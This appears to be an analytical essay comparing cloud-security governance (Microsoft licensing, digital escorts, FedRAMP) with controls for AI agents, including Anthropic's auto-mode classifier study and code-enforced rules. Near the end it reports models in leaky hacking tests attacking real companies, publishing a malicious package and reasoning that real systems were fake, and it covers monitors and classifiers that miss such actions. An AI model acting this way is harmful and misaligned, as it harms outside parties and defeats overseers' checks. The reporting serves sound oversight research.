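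The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual activity in a log of every access to a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only with its G5 licence. In 2024 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the list price of a G5 was nearly 60% higher than that of the G3 licence many agencies used. If a G3 licence cost $400 a year, an agency with 10,000 staff would have had to pay up to $2.4 million a year more for the G5, a bundle of products that included the log.

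Few if any of the other victims had paid for the detailed log. When Microsoft warned the Commerce Department, it could start the log only from that point, because it had never collected the earlier records. Microsoft first dated the theft there to 21 June, but other audit logs later showed that the hackers had had access since 6 June.

The State Department's purchase also protected organisations that had paid nothing, because its report led Microsoft to the other 21 organisations. An agency choosing a licence has little reason to consider that benefit to others. Customers will therefore tend to buy too little logging even if they understand what it does.

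Price was only one obstacle. The board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail, and the State Department's alerts drew on three years of experience. In 2021, after members of Congress criticised Microsoft for charging extra for basic security, the company offered federal customers a free year of Advanced Audit, which included the log. Microsoft's federal security leader told ProPublica that fewer agencies accepted the offer than the company had wanted. Agencies may have seen little point in building alerts around a log they would soon have to pay for, but some probably lacked the staff to use it even if it were free.

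The White House then asked Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in existing licences. Microsoft instead offered them free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. Former salespeople said they expected agencies to find the tools too much trouble to remove, and the Defense Department and many civilian agencies did begin to pay. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. The selection argument doesn't describe this case well, because Microsoft had built a control that worked and used it to sell a more expensive licence.

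In July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public, Microsoft agreed in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to provide the detailed email log and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically for civilian federal agencies, whatever their licence. This also dealt with the poor uptake, at least for collecting the records.

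CISA's director said the two sides had been working on the change for over a year, so officials were already seeking the concession before the intrusion, which probably sped it up.

### Controls that competitors already had

The log could reveal the intrusion but not prevent it. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it with controls that customers would never have seen. Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until this led to a major outage in 2021. It then stopped replacing them, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. Customers notice an outage within minutes but can't see the age of a key, so the decision fits the critics' premise that suppliers neglect what buyers can't observe. It does not fit their premise about delay, because an alert for old keys would have cost little and would not have held up a release.

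The flaw in the mail system also began with a feature visible to customers, who had asked for a single list of the signing keys for consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided the list without adequately updating the software that was supposed to distinguish the two kinds of key.

Other suppliers had better protection. Google records each token it issues, wherever possible, so a forged token fails because it isn't on record. Amazon's system signs each request so that the signature authorises only one specific action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. According to the board, these suppliers strengthened their login systems in response to a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Investigators have linked that campaign to the group behind the 2023 intrusion.

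These are difficult cases for the selection argument. The controls are almost invisible to buyers, and Google's overhaul must have been expensive. Google probably undertook it partly because it had lost its own intellectual property in the 2009 attack, so it was protecting itself as well as outsiders. Microsoft also had more to rebuild, since its consumer login system was over 20 years old. The board learned about the competitors' controls from the competitors themselves, and it did not find that each of them had every control it recommended. Even so, suppliers selling to similar customers made quite different choices, so commercial pressure left them some room to choose.

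The board suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. This would slow some releases, which is inconsistent with the strong form of the enabling claim. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), board member Rob Joyce credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its foundations.

### Digital escorts

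The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft maintained its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that for nearly a decade the company had reconciled this practice with the requirement by using "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. When an engineer abroad asked to do a repair, an escort joined a video call and pasted the engineer's commands into the government's system.

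Escorts were meant to serve as a check, but many couldn't judge the work they were letting through. A contractor's job advertisement in January 2025 offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". Federal guidance on escorting maintenance staff in restricted offices had long said that the escort should be technically qualified. A person who approves an AI agent's actions without understanding them is in much the same position as these escorts.

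Cost and speed influenced the design. Indy Crowley, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said that defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said escorts let Microsoft "go to market faster". Another former employee recalled that people who obstructed growth "did not stay".

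Microsoft might have been able to afford more skilled escorts. One contractor had a team of about 50. Paying each of them $90 an hour instead of $18, for 2,000 hours a year, would have cost $7.2 million more a year. Microsoft's federal cloud business was worth billions. Other contractors employed escorts too, so the total would have been higher, and skilled engineers with clearances may not want to spend their days pasting in other people's commands. But the estimate suggests that Microsoft had options between $18 escorts and an all-American workforce.

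Defense Department officials say they didn't know about the arrangement, so they would have had no reason to ask for these controls. A spokesperson for the department's IT agency said "literally no one seems to know anything about this." Microsoft said it had disclosed the practice. But in August, ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

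Microsoft also argued that the escort was only one safeguard. Its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data, and it used automated code reviews and an internal approval process to catch dangerous changes. Nair called the remaining risk "minimal". ProPublica did not establish that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, but escorts who couldn't recognise an attack would probably not have reported it.

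Schneier (2025), in *Another Supply Chain Vulnerability*, doubted that the government could avoid foreign labour altogether, writing that making anything "US-only is hard, and often infeasible." Dudley (2025), in *Microsoft Used China-Based Support for Multiple U.S. Agencies, Potentially Exposing Sensitive Data*, quoted Microsoft's competitors, whose statements are some evidence against this. Google said the staff supporting its sensitive government systems met the official location, citizenship and clearance requirements. Amazon and Oracle said only that they did not use support from China for federal customers, which leaves open whether they used engineers in other countries.

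Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. In September, the department restricted the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they opened to others, ProPublica reported. Suppliers must also log who escorted whom and which commands they ran. In December, President Trump signed a defence law that bars anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

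The rule on skill does more than the ban to fix escorting itself, since an unqualified escort can't supervise an engineer from any country. It is also harder to enforce, because an official can check where somebody works from a personnel file, but has to plant commands and measure how many an escort catches to check the escort's competence.

### FedRAMP

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to make its move to the cloud faster and safer. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services separately. FedRAMP would let agencies share one review, which is a sensible application of the weak form of the enabling claim. If 20 agencies would each have spent 500 hours reviewing the same service, sharing one 500-hour review saves 9,500 hours.

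FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves and began using them while FedRAMP completed its own check. The Justice Department did this in 2020 with GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for highly sensitive data. In March 2026, ProPublica reported what happened next, based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

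FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. They said Amazon and Google routinely provided this much detail. Microsoft sent partial answers over several years. John Bergin, who handled the talks for the company, said the government had no standard for the diagrams and compared its requests to a "rock fetching exercise".

By October 2023 the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the product, equal to 12 weeks' work for one person. That averaged about 11 hours a month, so most of the delay was waiting. FedRAMP then ended the review, and both Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new team tried again in 2024 and reviewed two of the product's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

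FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. A refusal would have disrupted agencies that already depended on the product. Suppose its hidden weaknesses would do $30 million of harm on average, and a safer product was available at the same price. Refusing GCC High in 2020 would have been an easy decision. Once agencies had moved their data and leaving would cost them $50 million, approval became the cheaper choice. The reviewers may have decided reasonably in 2024, but by then the review came too late to keep a risky product out of agencies.

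Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. In its account of the approval, it also says that suppliers must keep reporting on their security afterwards and that each agency makes the final decision to accept the risk. Poor documentation doesn't prove poor protection, and ProPublica reports no breach resulting from the gaps in the review.

The outside assessors were little help. The supplier chooses and pays them, as with SOC 2. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms Microsoft hired had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the other declined to comment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns in confidence, which suggests it did not expect them to be fully candid in their official reports.

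Approved products could also have serious problems. The 2023 hackers got into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had approved. The board found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently cover good management of signing keys, so a supplier could meet them and still leave an old key in use.

In March 2025 the government announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which it tried first on low-risk services and later on moderate-risk ones. Suppliers replace much of their written description with evidence that software can check repeatedly, and those in the trial did not need an agency sponsor. Meanwhile, the administration cut FedRAMP to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Its director said they were "entirely focused on" approving services at a record pace.

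The redesign could improve on the old process in two ways. Repeated checks can catch a server that somebody leaves unencrypted after the system's diagram was drawn. Quick decisions also make it easier for officials to refuse a product, because agencies don't yet depend on it. If FedRAMP had decided on GCC High in the summer of 2020, far fewer agencies would have been using it.

Automated checks cover only the parts of a system that the supplier has connected to them, and the reviewers of GCC High could not get a complete account of where the data went. A record number of approvals is not evidence of good reviews unless FedRAMP also finds out how many weaknesses the reviews missed. FedRAMP's parent agency, the General Services Administration, says that oversight is now stronger and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information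 to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to use that information.

The same problem could arise with AI tools. Under agreements announced in 2025, agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents, as ProPublica noted in a 2026 article on lessons from the cloud. At those prices, agencies may come to depend on a tool long before anyone has finished checking it.

### Protections that come switched on

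Suppliers have also taken over, without charge, some controls that used to be the customer's job. In 2017 a company working for the Republican Party left data on almost 200 million American voters in Amazon storage that anyone could open. Amazon's storage was private unless a customer changed the settings, so the mistake was the customer's. But there were many such leaks, and news reports usually named Amazon. In 2018 Amazon added a free switch that blocks public access across a whole account. Since April 2023 it has applied the block to all new storage folders unless the customer turns it off.

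Incidents and low cost seem to explain this better than liability, since the contracts left the responsibility with customers. The evidence for the selection argument is mixed. Anyone could see a leaked file and trace it to Amazon's service, so the company had a reputation to protect, as Akerlof's account of brand names would predict. But most of the people exposed were not Amazon's customers, and critics would expect a supplier to do little for them. Amazon also took more than four years to make a free option the default, and customers' older folders kept their existing settings.

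A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, is harder to present as an aid to innovation because it slows people down. If 10,000 employees each spend ten extra seconds logging in every day, their employer loses about 28 hours of work a day. Microsoft nevertheless switched it on for new business customers in 2019 as part of a free package of security settings, and later extended the package to many existing customers. In 2022 it reported that organisations with the package had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. New customers may differ from old ones, so the package may not account for the whole difference.

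Better evidence comes from Google, which automatically enrolled 150 million personal accounts in two-step verification in 2021 and reported that break-ins among them fell by half. The users had not volunteered, so the fall can't be due to careful people signing up, although Google began with accounts that already had a backup way to log in.

Suppliers themselves gain when customers use a second login factor, because stolen accounts lead to support calls and disputes over charges run up by thieves. They can also give away a basic version and sell a better one. Microsoft charges extra for tools that let a company require the second factor only in certain situations, such as a login from an unfamiliar place.

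Other suppliers left the choice to customers until something went wrong. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to target about 165 customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. The accounts they entered had no second factor. Snowflake said it had found no breach of its own platform, a fair defence under shared responsibility. Later that year, it made a second factor standard for people logging in to new accounts with a password.

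Critics of the enabling claim can explain why Snowflake waited, since customers suffered most of the harm and might have disliked having to use a second factor. They have more trouble explaining why Microsoft acted in 2019 without a comparable scandal. Stolen passwords were common and well understood, the remedy was cheap, and Microsoft could count the break-ins it prevented. It had no similar count for old signing keys, which cause no visible trouble until someone steals one.

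## Which controls are being built for AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents have to decide which protections to build, buy or do without, much as cloud suppliers did. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a market survey from November, lists 46 vendors and product families and compares 23 products. The vendors come from compliance, identity, data management, security and other businesses, so buyers can tell little about what a product does from the label "AI governance".

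### What vendors sell and developers document

Some products only show a company what its agents are doing. These include logs, dashboards and inventories of the agents in use, even those that staff set up without telling anyone. Identity products give every agent its own login and permissions. Without them, ten agents might share one employee's login, and the company couldn't cut off a faulty one without stopping the other nine. Other products, including filters, approval prompts and limits enforced in code, can block an agent's action before it happens.

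Dion Hinchcliffe, who wrote the Frontier survey, warns buyers not to confuse these functions. One product may list every agent in a company but control only a few of them. Another may reliably block a payment without any information about the business rule behind it. Hinchcliffe also presents governance as an aid to innovation, counting faster approval and less rework among its returns, but still calls a register of agents incomplete if nothing enforces the rules. A buyer can evidently want both speed and enforcement. The survey relies on public evidence and doesn't measure market share, so it can't show which products companies buy most.

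*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how common each control is. It compiles public information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025. The index covers eight kinds of information about safety, testing and social impact for each agent, and in 135 of the 240 cases none was found. Information was missing most often for agents that automate office work (66% of cases) and least often for chat assistants (44%).

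| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A route for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| A general safety framework | 15 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Isolation from other systems | 9 |
| A stable identity that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
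| Safety tests by an outside organisation | 3 |

Developers documented a compliance standard five times as often as a safety result. Critics of the claim that governance aids innovation would expect this gap. However, the index covers only public documents, so a developer that carefully isolates its agent but doesn't disclose this gets the same entry as one that doesn't isolate its agent at all. The figures are therefore good evidence that buyers can't observe safety, but much weaker evidence about which controls exist.

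The agents made by HubSpot, a marketing software company, have no documented isolation, but they work mainly on a customer's internal data and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside. The company lists several compliance certifications and says an outside firm tested the system by trying to break into it. HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results, so buyers can't tell how the agent performed.

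Even a documented control may be clumsy. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment. If the returns company used such a platform, halting a faulty refund agent would also halt the agent that handles exchanges, so a manager would probably hesitate longer. The index excludes single-purpose agents like the refund agent, and it is now almost a year old.

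### Can people supervise a machine?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person who sees it recognises a bad action. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and finds that lawmakers and officials similarly rely on people to recognise mistakes by software that informs government decisions. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

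Most research suggests that people can't provide the protection these policies promise. They tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and instructions to check it. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule software that predicts reoffending, but often to detain people it recommended for release. Explaining a recommendation can also increase people's trust in it when it is wrong.

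Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that would not let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may adopt it if an official has to approve each decision. If the official can't catch the errors, the public gets the bad algorithm without the protection. The official also takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed sloppy investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

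The same could happen at the returns company. Even if its engineers know that fraudsters can easily fool the agent, the directors may launch it because it has an approval prompt. When a $5,000 fraud gets through, the directors can blame the employee who clicked "approve". The prompt would then have done more harm than good, unless it stopped enough other frauds to make up for the launch.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In one American county, child welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors, and people use advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Green accepts that better design could help but doubts that it would be enough, and would instead require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm, and any human oversight of it, improves decisions. Agencies could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that evidence. This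 moves the check from each decision to the adoption of the system, and it would certainly slow deployment.

Green's examples mostly involve uncertain judgements about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A programmer can see that a command deletes a database, so approval prompts for AI agents might work better than the human oversight in those examples.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

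Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In March 2026 the company introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that separates safe actions from risky ones, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

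Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of the prompts at that point, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. As with approval boards, such a rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they clearly read some of what it showed them, but people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger. Users' settings are more revealing. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or turned off the prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

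Anthropic then measured the catch rate. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

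People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by people alone, by the classifier alone, and by neither.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

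If a person had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, a rate only 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Like Microsoft's digital escorts, they provided little check on the commands they approved, although lack of skill can't be the main reason in this case.

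The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no database or reputation to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. These factors are unlikely to explain all of a 75 percentage point gap. The result applies to people who see a long series of mostly harmless prompts, though, so it doesn't show how well a manager would review three large refunds a day.

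A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. Anthropic's false-alarm figures come from an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case more carefully.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
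| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

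Anthropic accepted more missed harm in return for fewer interruptions. With the first stage alone, the checks would block 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions instead of four, but they would miss far fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's choice may still be safer in practice, because users who face constant false alarms can switch the checks off.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want a favourable result, since agents that run longer do more work. Its other comparisons are weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects. The same problem affects the company's claim that business customers using auto mode produce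 about 25% more code changes.

Outside testers provide a partial check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with invented cases and recommended improvements. The share of all its attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, the classifier had almost nothing left to stop, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks.

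Anthropic has also changed what it compares auto mode with. It earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action. In August it made auto mode the default for most subscribers because the mode did better than a typical user. Both claims can be true if careful reviewers are rare. The company still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

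The experiment is good evidence against the idea that dislike of friction always leads to worse controls. Anthropic wanted fewer interruptions, and it replaced a prompt that people mostly ignored with a classifier that caught over six times as many dangerous commands. The classifier is also less visible than the prompt, since few users notice it when it lets their work continue. The selection argument implies the opposite result. However, conditions were favourable, because Anthropic could measure the catch rate and many of the failures would hurt its own paying customers.

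### Rules enforced in code

A correctly written refund limit blocks every refund above it, whereas a classifier can make mistakes. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how much of an agent's behaviour such rules could control. They took the rules for three simulated agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%). For 88 of them, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

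The researchers then ran the agents with and without these checks. Without them, the agents had the rules only as written instructions, and in 20% to 78% of runs they broke at least one that code could have enforced. The 78% rate was for the medical assistant when simulated users were trying to make it misbehave. A newer model cut the airline agent's rate from 52% to 20%. The checks made all of these violations impossible.

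The checks did not make the agents less useful.

| Agent, using GPT-5 | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 68% | 70% |
| Car | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 59% | 67% |

The airline result is a difference of one task out of 50, so it shows only that the checks did little harm. The other two gains are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then find a permitted way to finish the task. An agent without the checks carries on and gets the wrong result.

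This supports the weak form of the enabling claim, since a gate made some agents better at their jobs. The experiment didn't measure how long engineers take to write and test the rules, so a company in a hurry might still leave them out. It is also limited because other AI models played the users and a model wrote most of the medical assistant's rules. Models released since GPT-5 probably break fewer written rules, but the researchers' argument would still hold for companies that can't tolerate a single serious failure.

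Code could not enforce a quarter of the requirements. Simple checks can't be used to determine whether an agent has invented a fact or whether a customer has really asked for compensation. General-purpose agents are even harder to control with such checks. A coding agent can do so many things that nobody could list every harmful command in advance, which is why Anthropic uses a classifier.

### Test environments with an open door

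A rule in code protects people only if it is switched on, and between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which nobody had made sure that the rules were on.

All four happened while Anthropic was measuring how well its Claude models could hack. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

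One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used a password stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

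Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Trying to open an outside website from inside the environment would probably have revealed the configuration mistake within minutes. Checking a sample of records was unlikely to find it, because the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later reviewed. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

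The false statement about internet access may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

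Anthropic says the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents it was tested on. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so that an agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. But the company believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents if it had worked as intended.

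The incidents fit two premises of the selection argument: customers couldn't see whether the test environments were sealed, and strangers suffered the harm. They don't fit the premise about delay, because the missing check would have taken little effort or time, and there is no sign that anyone left it out to save time. Isolation can fail even when a company has set it up properly. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

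Anthropic now wants its own staff and outside testers to confirm that each evaluation is isolated before it starts, and to use monitors that can stop a running test. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it introduced new safeguards, and also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

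### AIUC-1

Certificates for agents appeal to buyers, who can't inspect an agent's test environment or try 1,000 dangerous commands on it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced one of the first, AIUC-1, in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and its supporters describe it as a SOC 2 for agents.

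AIUC-1 corrects some of SOC 2's weaknesses. An AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent, whereas the returns company could get a SOC 2 report that left out its refund agent. AIUC-1 also combines a review of policies and safeguards with outside tests, at least every three months, of how the agent behaves under attack. Outside tests were the rarest item in the AI Agent Index, so a certificate that made them routine would fill the largest gap.

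Passing such tests still leaves some risk. If testers try 500 ways to trick the refund agent and none works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a gang that sent 500 messages would have a 95% chance of getting at least one false refund, so the company would still need a cap on total refunds. And if it updates its agent every month, two out of three updates will go live before the next round of tests.

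The certificate also has some of the same problems as SOC 2. The company that wants it pays for it, and many of the requirements concern policies, plans and named responsibilities, which are easy to document. A buyer who sees only the certificate learns no more about the test results than HubSpot's customers learn about the results of its security test. Shops should ask which attacks the testers tried, how many worked and which version of the agent they tested.

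As with Underwriters Laboratories, insurance could make the testing more honest, because an insurer that certifies an error-prone agent may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. AIUC therefore has a reason to care about duplicate refunds and successful frauds, but much less reason to care about shoppers who are wrongly refused, since few of them will make a claim.

On paper, AIUC-1 corrects the flaws of privacy seals more than it repeats them. Edelman's study of those seals suggests how to test whether it works: compare incidents at certified agents with incidents at similar uncertified ones. The scheme is probably too new for that, but an insurer will collect much of the necessary data as it handles claims.

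### What each side predicted

The main positions lead to different expectations about agents, and none of them fits all the evidence.

| Position | Expectation for agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form of the enabling claim | Some controls make agents more useful | Supported by the rules in code and, less firmly, by auto mode |
| Strong form of the enabling claim | Good governance causes no delay | Contradicted by Anthropic's pauses in testing and training |
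| Selection argument | Visible controls displace effective ones | Mixed: certificates are better documented than tests, but a classifier replaced a visible prompt |
| Case for gates | Controls that can stop an action are worth their delay | Supported for working gates; approval prompts caught little |

The Claude Code experiment poses a problem for both sides. The approval prompts that some critics defend because they slow an agent down let through 86% of dangerous commands. Supporters of the enabling claim can fairly say that the replacement and the rules in code cause little delay. But both still refuse some actions, so supporters can't fairly say that companies can do without controls that do this.

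The evidence for the selection argument is strongest where outsiders could not check a control and the harm fell on third parties, as in the hacking tests. It is weakest where the developer could count failures that hurt its own customers. This suggests Anthropic's success with auto mode may not carry over to harms like wrongly refused refunds, which a company selling refund agents has little reason to count.

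A supporter of the strong form could reply that Anthropic's pauses resulted from too little governance, since a connection test before each evaluation would have taken minutes and might have prevented weeks of disruption. That is a good argument for the test, but the test would itself be a gate because it could stop an evaluation from starting.
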